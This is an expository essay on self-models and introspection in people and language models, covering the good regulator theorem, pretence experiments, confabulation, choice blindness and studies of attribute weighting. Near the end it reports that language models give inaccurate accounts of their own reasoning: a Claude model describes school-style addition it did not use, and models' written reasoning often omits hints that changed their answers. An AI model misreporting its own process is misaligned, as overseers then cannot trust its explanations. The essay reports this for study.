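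Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system with states *S* and a regulator with actions *R*, which together determine an outcome *Z*. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z* as small as possible, which means that the outcomes are as predictable as possible. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator acts according to a mapping

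*h*: *S* → *R*,

so that each state of the system leads to one definite action.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make the outcomes more predictable by favoring the action that leads to the more common outcome, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome. The variation then serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in that state.

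This is a much weaker claim than the title makes. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. Their definition of a model is also very weak. If one action leads to the same outcome whatever state the system is in, a regulator that always takes that action is optimal. The mapping from every state to that action counts as a model, although it retains no information about the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) adds that a regulator can satisfy the theorem without modeling the system in the usual sense of reconstructing its variables internally.

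An optimal regulator does not have to be good in the ordinary sense. A commenter on *fixing the good regulator theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill up with garbage. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as optimal, while one that fights the garbage with mixed success does not. Another commenter replies that one can choose the outcome variable so that making it predictable achieves a goal, but this takes extra work that the original theorem does not include.

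Some recent papers still accept the title's claim. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, denies that the theorem bears on consciousness but accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), by contrast, argues that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

One way to get a stronger result is to add a limit on memory, as johnswentworth does. The regulator has to store what it needs from its information about the system before it receives its task. If the possible tasks are varied enough for every difference in what that information could reveal about the system to matter, the regulator has to store everything the information reveals about it. A real model is then necessary, but only for a regulator that has to be ready for such a wide range of tasks. The network that tracked a ball had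 just one task, and an imprecise model was enough for it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead change what counts as having a model. Take a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. Suppose there is a set of combined thermostat and room states that all meet this goal, and the pair never leaves the set once in it. For each thermostat state, an observer can then list the room states that occur with it in the set, and treat that list as the thermostat's belief about the room. Virgo and colleagues prove that such beliefs always change consistently, meaning that each new belief includes every room state that could follow from the old one, given the thermostat's action and sensor reading. The new belief may also include room states that the evidence rules out, so information can be lost.

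In this sense every good regulator has a model, but the model can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so any belief an observer attributes to it never changes. The observer also decides where the regulator ends and its environment begins, and so can treat the part of a network that steers the spotlight as the regulator and the spotlight as part of its environment. If the regulator tracks the ball reliably, the observer can describe it as having beliefs about the spotlight. But the theorem doesn't establish whether these beliefs follow the spotlight closely, loosely or not at all. Finding that out for a particular network requires experiments like those of Piefke and colleagues.

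## People pretending not to know what they know

A person who finds out about her own surprise party still has to act surprised. She has to work out where she would have looked first, what she would have said, and how long she would have taken to recover if she hadn't known. The facts about the party don't help her much with this. Pretence is therefore useful for studying self-models, because a pretender reveals how she thinks her mind works without having to describe it. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) studied people's ability to pretend not to know something, using two guessing games, in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*.

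### Playing with the answer in view

In Battleship, 500 adults searched a 5 × 5 grid for three ships covering seven squares in total, using as few guesses as possible. In Hangman, 501 adults guessed letters to reveal a hidden word, knowing only its length and its category, such as fruit or US state. Everyone played five normal games and five pretend games. In the pretend games, the answer stayed on the screen, and players earned a bonus for playing as if it weren't there. The researchers said they would compare both the players' guesses and their timing with those of people who had no hints.

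A Battleship player who can see the ships but pretends she can't has to choose a square she would have chosen without seeing them, and hesitate for as long as that choice would have taken. She therefore needs some way to work out what she would guess, and how long she would take, if she didn't know where the ships were. She can't rely on copying her own normal games, because about half the players pretended before playing any normal games except one small practice game, and the main results held for them too.

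Pretenders needed 15.83 guesses on average to find all the ships, compared with 16.05 in normal games. A player who used the answer would need seven, and one who guessed at random would need almost 23. In Hangman, pretenders made more wrong guesses on the words that real players found harder, with a rank correlation of .97 across words.

Pretenders and real players also made similar guesses. When both groups continued Battleship games from the same two half-finished boards, the maps of where they clicked next had correlations of .58 and .87. The pretenders' misses tended to fall on squares or letters that would have looked promising to someone without the answer. Like real players, pretenders were slowest when their supposed uncertainty was moderate.

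Afterwards the players watched replays of other people's games and tried to spot the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time in both games, which is no better than chance. But pretend games did differ from real ones. A simple statistical classifier that used three features of each game was right 72% of the time in Battleship and 60% in Hangman.

### How the pretend games differed

In Hangman, pretenders made 2.80 wrong guesses per game, compared with 1.94 for real players. In both games, pretenders guessed less rationally than real players, choosing squares or letters with a lower chance of success given what they were supposed to know.

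One situation in Battleship shows this. A player who has hit both squares of a two-square boat can't tell whether she has hit part of the three-square submarine instead, unless she has already sunk the submarine. When the submarine was still afloat, real players checked for a third square 52% of the time and pretenders 22%. Once it had sunk, both groups checked 4% of the time. The pretenders knew when checking made sense, but they did it too rarely.

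The table shows how varied the games were and how strongly each guess affected the players' timing.

| Measure | Battleship, normal | Battleship, pretending | Hangman, normal | Hangman, pretending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in wrong guesses between a player's games (standard deviation) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 2.65 | 1.53 |
| How much faster hits were than misses | 109 ms | 293 ms | 386 ms | 297 ms |
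| How much slower the next guess was after a hit than after a miss | 182 ms | 236 ms | 986 ms | 667 ms |

In Battleship, but not in Hangman, pretenders overacted by exaggerating the timing patterns of real play. Some of the exaggeration may have arisen simply because clicking on a marked ship is probably quicker than finding an empty square that looks like a plausible guess.

In both games, pretenders avoided unusually lucky and unlucky rounds. In Hangman, they made too few mistakes on the very hard "DALAI LAMA" and too many on the easy "IOWA". They also tended to open with the same letter every time, whereas real players adjusted their first letter to the category and length of the word. Pretenders relied more on letters that are common in English generally.

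Pretenders did worst in a half-finished Hangman game in which they had to complete the fruit "_A_A_A". Among real players, 90% guessed B or N, presumably because they thought of BANANA. So did 78% of the pretenders who knew the word was BANANA, but only 29% of those who knew it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group chose letters that fit neither word. They seem to have realised that P would look suspicious, but not that a real player would have thought of BANANA at once.

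Mazor, Firestone and Phillips suggest that people have access to how they weigh options but not to how the options occur to them. The rules of Battleship determine every possible arrangement of ships, whereas a Hangman player has to think of words. If they are right, the self-model leaves out a whole stage of thinking, which does little harm until a task depends on that stage.

### A simplified model or the real process

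A pretender might not need a self-model if she could put the answer out of her mind and play as usual, because her ordinary thinking would produce realistic guesses and delays. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips argue against this explanation using the players' errors. If players had suppressed the answer imperfectly, it should have influenced their guesses and made their pretend games more varied than their real ones, because each game had a different answer. The pretend games were less varied, as one would expect if players were acting out a simplified idea of how they usually play.

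There are other reasons to doubt that players suppressed the answer. It was always on the screen, and Hangman players had to type the word before they started. Attempts to suppress a thought often strengthen it. Only 32 Battleship players and 10 Hangman players mentioned suppression when the researchers asked how they had done the task, and the main findings held without those players. Even so, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips accept that they cannot fully rule out suppression.

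The small variation in game length is weaker evidence for their claim than it looks. A real player depends on luck to hit a ship, but a pretender can decide when to hit one, so she could choose each guess by ordinary reasoning and still steer the game towards a normal length. The repeated opening letters are better evidence, since a player who was thinking afresh would have adapted her first guess to the category. But the PAPAYA result shows that the answer did affect what players guessed. They most likely used a simplified model, and the answer sometimes interfered with it.

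It is also unclear how much of the model was about the player herself, because the averages would look much the same if everyone had imitated a typical player. Researchers could test this by checking whether the games a player plays while pretending resemble her own normal games more than they resemble other people's.

People cannot really rerun their minds without something they already know, but a language model can do this in a sense. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the answers of copies of themselves that had not seen the biasing information.

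### Finding the keys

Being able to work out what they would have done also helps people remember what they did. In *Remembering what you did*, Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar (2026) propose that people, for example when looking for their keys, combine whatever trace of an action remains in memory with a self-model of what they would typically do.

Suppose that, based on her habits alone, she thinks there is a 0.50 chance that she left them in the kitchen, 0.30 in the office, 0.15 by the front door and 0.05 in the bedroom. She has a vague memory of seeing them in the bedroom. Say she is six times as likely to have this memory if she left them in the bedroom as if she left them in any of the other places. She multiplies the bedroom's 0.05 by six, which gives 0.30, and leaves the other numbers unchanged. The four numbers now add up to 1.25, so she divides each by 1.25 to make them add up to 1 again.

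| Place | Habits alone | With a faint trace (6 to 1) | With a clear trace (100 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Office | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Front door | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

With the faint trace, she should still look in the kitchen first, but the bedroom is now as good a second choice as the office. A clear trace would outweigh her habits. If she had no trace, she could use only the first column.

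This kind of self-model saves storage, because memory doesn't have to record what the model can already supply. If all four places were equally likely, recording where she left the keys would take two bits. With her habits, it takes 1.65 bits on average. If she left them in the kitchen 97% of the time and in each of the other three places 1% of the time, it would take about a quarter of a bit on average.

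The model can also learn. In the original example, the person eventually finds her keys in her coat and revises her idea of what she does with them. She could do this only because she found the keys, and many past actions leave no evidence that could correct a mistaken memory.

### When there is no memory

Sometimes the lack of a memory is informative. A woman who meets a new colleague may be sure that they have never met, because she would have remembered his face. The shopper who smelled no durian reasoned the same way, but about smell instead of memory.

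How much she can conclude depends on how memorable she thinks a meeting would have been. Suppose she starts with a 50% probability that they have met, and never remembers meetings that didn't happen. If she would remember a real meeting 90% of the time, having no memory of one lowers that probability to 9%. If she would remember it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to 41%. A person who overestimates her memory will therefore be too sure that things she doesn't remember did not happen.

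In his paper on absence, Mazor describes experiments in which people memorised lists and then judged whether words had been on them. They were more confident about their own name than about other names, both when it had been on the list and when it hadn't. Better memory alone would explain their confidence that it had been there, but they could be confident that it hadn't only if they also knew that they would have remembered it.

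In another experiment, Strack and colleagues led one group to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and another group to think the opposite. People then became more likely to judge a word to be new if it was the kind they believed was easier to remember. Because the researchers changed the beliefs themselves, this is good evidence that people use such beliefs when they make these judgements.

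The same kind of inference can reveal gaps in a self-model. People immediately notice a backwards N among ordinary Ns, so anyone who doesn't see one at a glance could stop looking. Yet people go on searching item by item, apparently because their self-model leaves out the fact that an unfamiliar letter would stand out. This gap wastes only a little time.

### Memories of guesses made minutes ago

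In *I would not have done that*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember their own recent decisions. In the first of three experiments, 300 people searched a grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for every white square they touched. After three more rounds, they were shown where all the black squares in the first round had been, and could earn up to two dollars by repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. They touched 8.61 white squares on average, compared with 13.78 in the original round, although typically little more than two minutes had passed.

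Many people knew they had left out some mistakes, but others did not. Those who thought they had touched the same number of white squares had touched about five fewer. A separate group who only estimated their number of mistakes also guessed much too low, so people were not leaving out mistakes just to finish sooner. The shortfall could still reflect a general tendency to forget actions, since better games had fewer actions.

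The other two experiments removed this problem by having people make and then recall a fixed number of choices. In each experiment, 100 people chose one of three boxes on every trial. One box contained valuable gems and the other two worthless stones, and a label showed how many items each box held. People later recalled 70% of their successful choices and 63% of their unsuccessful ones in one experiment, and 69% and 62% in the other. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

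Their errors followed a pattern. When people misremembered a choice, about 65% of the time they picked the more sensible of the two boxes they had not chosen, the one with the higher number. They also tended to avoid a position that never held gems, although they had not known this when they began choosing.

These errors suggest that people fill gaps in memory with what would have made sense. But Sawa and colleagues point out that people may just make the decision again and report the result. This shortcut needs no separate model of the earlier self, and it works well if the person still decides in the same way. It fails when she has learned something since, because she then attributes her present knowledge to her past self. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of reconstruction than of a self-model.

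### How a biased self-model can survive

A person who uses her self-model to reconstruct her actions, and then updates the self-model from those reconstructions, may never discover that it is wrong. Suppose someone leaves her keys in the kitchen half the time and in the bedroom the other half, but believes she leaves them in the kitchen 80% of the time. Her memory trace points to the right room three times out of four, so she gives the room it points to three times the weight. When it points to the bedroom, she weighs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the bedroom against 0.8 for the kitchen, and concludes that she left them in the kitchen. When it points to the kitchen, she concludes the same. If she never checks, she will remember leaving the keys in the kitchen every time, and her self-model will become even less accurate.

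The bias grows only if she stores her best guess as a fact, and she could avoid this by keeping track of her uncertainty. When the trace points to the bedroom, the chance that the keys were in the kitchen is 57%, and when it points to the kitchen, the chance is 92%. The trace points to each room half the time, so the average is about 75%. This is already closer to the truth than 80%, and repeated updates would keep correcting the error.

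Flattering self-models may survive in a similar way. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar cite experiments in which people divided money between themselves and a partner, and later overestimated how much they had given away, even when they were paid to be accurate, because they selectively forgot their selfish decisions. In another study, people took an intelligence test and months later remembered correct answers to questions they had never seen. Someone who believes she is generous or clever may remember her actions in a way that fits the belief, and those memories then support it. These studies are consistent with such a loop, but they did not track anyone's self-model through it.

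### Habits in place of memories

Some people with amnesia confabulate, sincerely reporting things they did not do. When asked about yesterday, hospital patients who confabulate often describe their routine from before they fell ill. One patient, a shopkeeper known as B.E., used to earn extra money by counting stock for other shops. Seven weeks after an operation on a brain aneurysm, he kept describing stocktakes that had never happened, often in shops where he had never worked.

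The account of the lost keys would predict this if the trace carried no information but still felt like a memory. With only habits to go on, a healthy person would say her keys are probably in the kitchen because she usually leaves them there, whereas a confabulating patient remembers putting them there. Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar suggest that in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, the brain's record of events is corrupted but the sense of familiarity survives. In Alzheimer's disease, that sense may be lost as well. When asked whether they read the paper this morning, people with Alzheimer's tend to answer that they always do, which may be true and doesn't claim a specific memory.

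Other papers explain the same reports differently. According to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, confabulating patients mistake repeated events for unique ones. B.E.'s unfamiliar shops fit a self-model somewhat better, because a model can generate events that never happened. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* discusses failures to search memory properly or check what is retrieved. This is compatible with the self-model account, since a self-model could supply the false memory and poor checking could let it through. But the paper also links confabulation to damage in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which Mazor, Seghezzi and Manohar consider a hub for knowledge about the self. If the self-model depended mainly on that region, the damage should impair the model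 that supposedly produces the confabulations. Mazor and colleagues think this knowledge is spread across the brain, which may be why enough of it survives to produce them.

Habits can't explain every confabulation either. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted. He seems to have been looking for a plausible way to reconcile his answers, and healthy people sometimes do something similar when they explain their choices.

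## Reports of why a choice was made, in people and in language models

Healthy people readily give reasons for their choices. A woman can say why she took a job or why she likes a neighbour, but if asked how she remembered her mother's maiden name, she can only say that it came to her. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that she has no more insight into how she made those judgements than into how she remembered the name. They thought people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that the reasons they give are guesses an outsider could have made just as well. Later experiments with people, and then with language models, provide evidence of greater access for at least one kind of choice.

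### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying to influence people with the smell of the clothes, which didn't work, and had not planned to study position. They suspected that the effect came from shoppers' habit of looking at everything before choosing.

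In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The pair was meant to make them think of Tide. Across eight such word pairs, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

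People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. But they rated it no lower than students who had watched it without the noise.

Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord moving. They typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds of this hint. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint. So even the people who named the right hint may have picked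 it because it sounded helpful.

### Reasons drawn from general theories

According to Nisbett and Wilson, a person who has to say why she did something usually considers what commonly causes people to do it and names whatever seems plausible. Her theory may come from her culture or her own past observations, or she may make it up on the spot. If it happens to fit the case, her report is true, but it isn't grounded, because she would have said the same if something else had caused her choice.

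It follows that people should be right when the real cause is plausible, and that outsiders with the same theories should be right equally often. Nisbett and Bellows tested both predictions by asking women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was going to meet the reader later. The women judged the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not read the file estimated how much such facts would influence their own judgements.

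| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with the facts' real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | .99 | .94 |
| How likeable she is | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | .84 | .14 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

People share a theory about what makes a person seem intelligent, and here the theory was correct. The observers' answers correlated .98 with the real effects, slightly better than the readers' did. On the other three judgements, the readers knew almost nothing about what had influenced them, but their answers still agreed with the observers'. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had no privileged access to the causes of their own judgements.

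The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, and averaging hides whatever individuals may know about themselves. If the car accident touched one reader and put off another, and both reported this correctly, the effects and the reports would both cancel out in the average. Critics also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" people supposedly cannot access, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. One reanalysis of the job-application experiment found clear evidence of access.

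Nisbett and Wilson conceded several limits to their evidence. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted what would influence people no better than people reported it. A shopper might deny the effect of position because admitting it would sound silly. An influence planted by the experimenters may also be only one of several causes, so someone who names a different cause could be right. And the experiments don't show that people could never report accurately, for example if someone warned them to pay attention to their thinking or stopped them in the middle of it.

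*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings, argues that sceptics have misidentified what introspection is about. A shopper might say that she chose the last pair, on the right, because it felt softer. It may have felt softer to her, and if so, she reported her experience correctly. But she is wrong or ignorant about why it felt softer than the other pairs, which were made of identical nylon.

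### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. With four pairs on the table, about a quarter of people would have picked the right-hand one anyway, and they may have been correct to say that position had not influenced them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistaken reports from individuals, and called the effect they observed choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented the method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists cited constantly but had not developed into a research programme.

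In the experiment, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The total rises to at most 26% if everyone who later claimed to have suspected something is included. When people had unlimited time to choose and the two faces were quite different, they still caught no more than 27% at the time. These figures are somewhat too high, because anyone who has caught one switch starts looking out for others.

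Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for switched faces with the reasons they gave for faces they had really chosen. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some of the reasons cannot have been true. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say she liked dark hair, which only the woman in the switched photograph had. Other participants praised a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so their reasons still contained some information about the original choice. Many remarks were so general that they could have described either face.

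In a later study with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom again found that people seldom noticed the switch, and that in a memory test afterwards they often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen. None of the participants had the brain damage that causes confabulation in amnesia.

The experiment shows that people can produce convincing reasons without access to the real ones, so an explanation's fluency and confidence are poor evidence that it is true. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that all reasons are produced this way, since the false ones sound just like the others. The similarity doesn't establish this, because false memories can also be as vivid as true ones, and not every memory is false. The participant may have known why she preferred the blonde woman when she chose her, and lost track of the reason a few seconds later, when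 she was holding the wrong photograph.

There is also some doubt about whether people really fail to notice. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that people's pupils widened when the experimenters presented the wrong outcome, whether or not people reported it. They also found that choice blindness depends heavily on details of the experiment's design, and they think many people notice the mismatch but hesitate to speak up. For *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which they hinted that the experimenter was incompetent or reliable. People reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, presumably because a mistake was then easier to believe and less awkward to point out.

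Johansson rejected this kind of explanation early on, telling the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the experiment had shown the effect to be real and not a fear of saying something odd. A comparison of autistic and non-autistic participants also gave no sign that social pressure was responsible. Wider pupils don't show that participants noticed, since a brain can register that something is wrong without the person becoming aware of it. But if many participants did notice and played along, they were being polite rather than confabulating, and their invented reasons are not evidence about self-knowledge.

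### Weights that people report and weights that fit their choices

Both research programmes study causes that an experimenter has hidden. People mostly want to know more ordinary things about their own choices, such as how much a flat's size matters to them compared with its kitchen. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of self-knowledge in five studies with 1,144 people in total.

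The usual theory of such choices is that a person gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.8 and 0.1. Then

A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555
B: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62

and she takes B. Someone who cared equally about both attributes would take A. After enough choices of this kind, a researcher can work backwards to the weights that explain them best.

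People sometimes take shortcuts in this calculation. Morris and colleagues allowed for three: deciding by a single attribute, weighting all relevant attributes equally, and considering which option is better on an attribute but not by how much. The full calculation best described the choices of only about 40% of participants. Earlier researchers assumed everyone used it, so they may have blamed people for misreporting weights they never had.

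Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine attributes. At the start, the researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but didn't tell them they would be asked about it. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used each shortcut. Observers in a separate group each saw all of one participant's choices and tried to infer the same weights and shortcuts, with a bonus for accuracy. The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights. I calculated the observers' figures from the published differences.

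| Choices | Participants | Participants who used more than one attribute | Observers | Participants who reported their method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | .80 | .75 | .63 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | .86 | .82 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | .57 | .52 | .32 | 47% |

Guessing would identify the right method one time in six. People who decide by a single attribute only have to name it to get a perfect correlation. They made up about half the sample in the studies of homes, so the table also gives the figures without them. Morris and colleagues also measured the loss in people's reports directly, by estimating how much of the information in the fitted weights the reports contained. The estimates were 79% and 81% for homes and 72% for films, so the loss is small.

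Hardly anyone expected this result. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision researchers, who predicted a correlation of .44 on average. Only three predicted .80, and nobody predicted a higher figure. The researchers were right about the methods, though, with an average prediction of 36%.

The observers' results matter most for Nisbett and Wilson's argument. Observers did worse than participants, even though they had the same theories about homes and films as everyone else, had seen the same choices and, unlike the participants, had money at stake. This suggests that people have some privileged access to their own weights. But a participant could have relied on knowledge about herself that the observer lacked, such as that she has always hated small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience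 of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the participant. They admit that these findings don't rule it out.

Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics measured explained the variation. People who considered themselves introspective were no more accurate than others.

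By contrast, a student thesis, Farber (2026), found little sign that people know what drives their choices. It had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them, and a random pick would be right about 11% of the time. People may know less about why they eat what they eat. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights accurately. If the estimate of the most important attribute is often wrong, even people with perfect self-knowledge will often seem not to know which attribute matters most to them.

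### Why both sets of findings can be true

A person can know the weights she gives to attributes without knowing that position affects her choices. Morris and colleagues asked participants only about attributes in the table, and they shuffled the order of the options and the attributes. A participant's slight preference for whatever was on the right would have made her choices a little less predictable without pushing any weight in a particular direction. She could get a correlation of .9 and still deny, as the shoppers did, that position had influenced her.

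The standards also differ. A person gets a high correlation if she has the relative sizes of the weights roughly right. Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people could identify one particular influence, usually one they had no reason to suspect, so each person could only pass or fail. A rough idea of the weights helps someone choosing a flat with her partner, because it tells the couple which advertisements to ignore, but it would not help a shop assistant decide where to put the expensive stockings.

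Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would describe their own mental processes no more accurately than observers do, but Morris and colleagues found that people do better. This may be partly because the job-application experiment compared averages over many readers, which hide personal differences, whereas Morris and colleagues compared each person's report with her own choices. If people know mainly how they differ from others, only the second comparison can detect that knowledge.

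People might still be reporting what they have long known about themselves, without observing anything as they choose. Morris and colleagues suggest changing someone's weights in a way she could not have predicted and seeing whether her reports change too. This is hard to do with people but fairly easy with a language model.

### Giving a language model hidden preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy, Morris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, meaning they trained the finished models further on new examples. Each example described a choice by one of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five weights, drawn at random from −100 to 100, for features such as ceiling height, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The examples included 50 choices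 by each character but not the weights.

To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each character and estimated the weights behind those choices with logistic regression. This assumes that the chance of choosing option *a* over option *b* is

P(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*D*), where *D* = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + *w*₅(*a*₅ − *b*₅),

and finds the weights *w* that make the observed choices most likely. The estimates had a correlation of .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had worked.

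Then, in separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making a choice as one of the characters and to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. These conversations contained no earlier choices, so the model could not infer its preferences from its own behaviour. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the models without fine-tuning, the correlations were .10 and −.01, so common sense about what Macbeth might want explains very little of the result.

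Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights, using the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The weights were random, so the models could not have worked out Thor's from Macbeth's. They must already have contained much of the information that was missing from their earlier reports. Similarly, one of Piefke and colleagues' networks carried information about its own attention but barely used it.

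The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models. Without giving any examples, the researchers asked the models to make choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations between reported and estimated weights rose from .46 and .40 before the training in reporting to .71 and .70 afterwards.

This last result is harder to interpret than the others because the model's ideas about Jean Valjean's breakfast presumably come from general knowledge, so another model with similar knowledge might guess the weights quite well. Training may have taught the models to turn such knowledge into sensible numbers. Asking a second model to guess the first one's weights would be a useful check, much as Morris and colleagues used observers.

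Plunkett and colleagues say the trained models did about as well as people, but the figures are not really comparable. The human figures average one correlation per person, each calculated over nine attributes, and half the people choosing homes used only one attribute. For the models, a single correlation covers 500 attributes belonging to 100 characters.

It is also unclear whether the models' reports of their weights depend on those weights. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test this. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might have separately trained the model to choose low ceilings and to report that low ceilings matter. The report would then match the preference because both came from the same examples. If someone later changed the preference without further training on examples, the report would stay the same. Such a report is not grounded in the preference, but it is accurate and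 useful until one changes without the other. Tests in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations come closer to settling the question, because they change the inner state directly.

There was already evidence that models can learn to predict their own answers. But a model can do that by working out the answer and then describing it, without knowing how it reached the answer. Reporting how much weight it gave each factor in a choice requires more, because the answer doesn't contain those weights.

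### How a model says it adds

Models can also give a wrong account of what they do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One estimated that the total was somewhere in the nineties, and the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5.

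This answer fits the pattern Nisbett and Wilson described. It is the standard explanation of how people add, which appeared many times in the model's training text. Nothing in that text described the method the model had developed. The tracing method is limited because it relies on a simplified substitute for parts of the network, but the researchers also changed the components they had identified and checked that the output changed as expected.

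The contrast with Plunkett and colleagues' results resembles the one between the stockings and the weights. People put preferences into words, such as a preference for low ceilings, and a model trained on human text has plenty of practice in describing them. How the model finds a last digit is a detail of its internal computation. Morris and colleagues doubt that people could report comparable details of their own decisions, such as exactly how the brain accumulates evidence for one option over another. A person who can't tell how she remembered a name usually says so, but the model described a method instead.

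If the model had written out the carrying before it gave the total, the school method might have been a true description, because a model can use its own earlier words as it continues. Many current models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Such a passage is both a report and part of the process it reports, so it is more informative than an explanation given afterwards, but it can still leave out what decided the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test also measures only what a model mentions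 unprompted. As Plunkett and colleagues note, a model may be able to report other influences if asked, just as about a third of the students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" agreed, when asked, that the words had probably affected them.

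## Confidence as a one-number report

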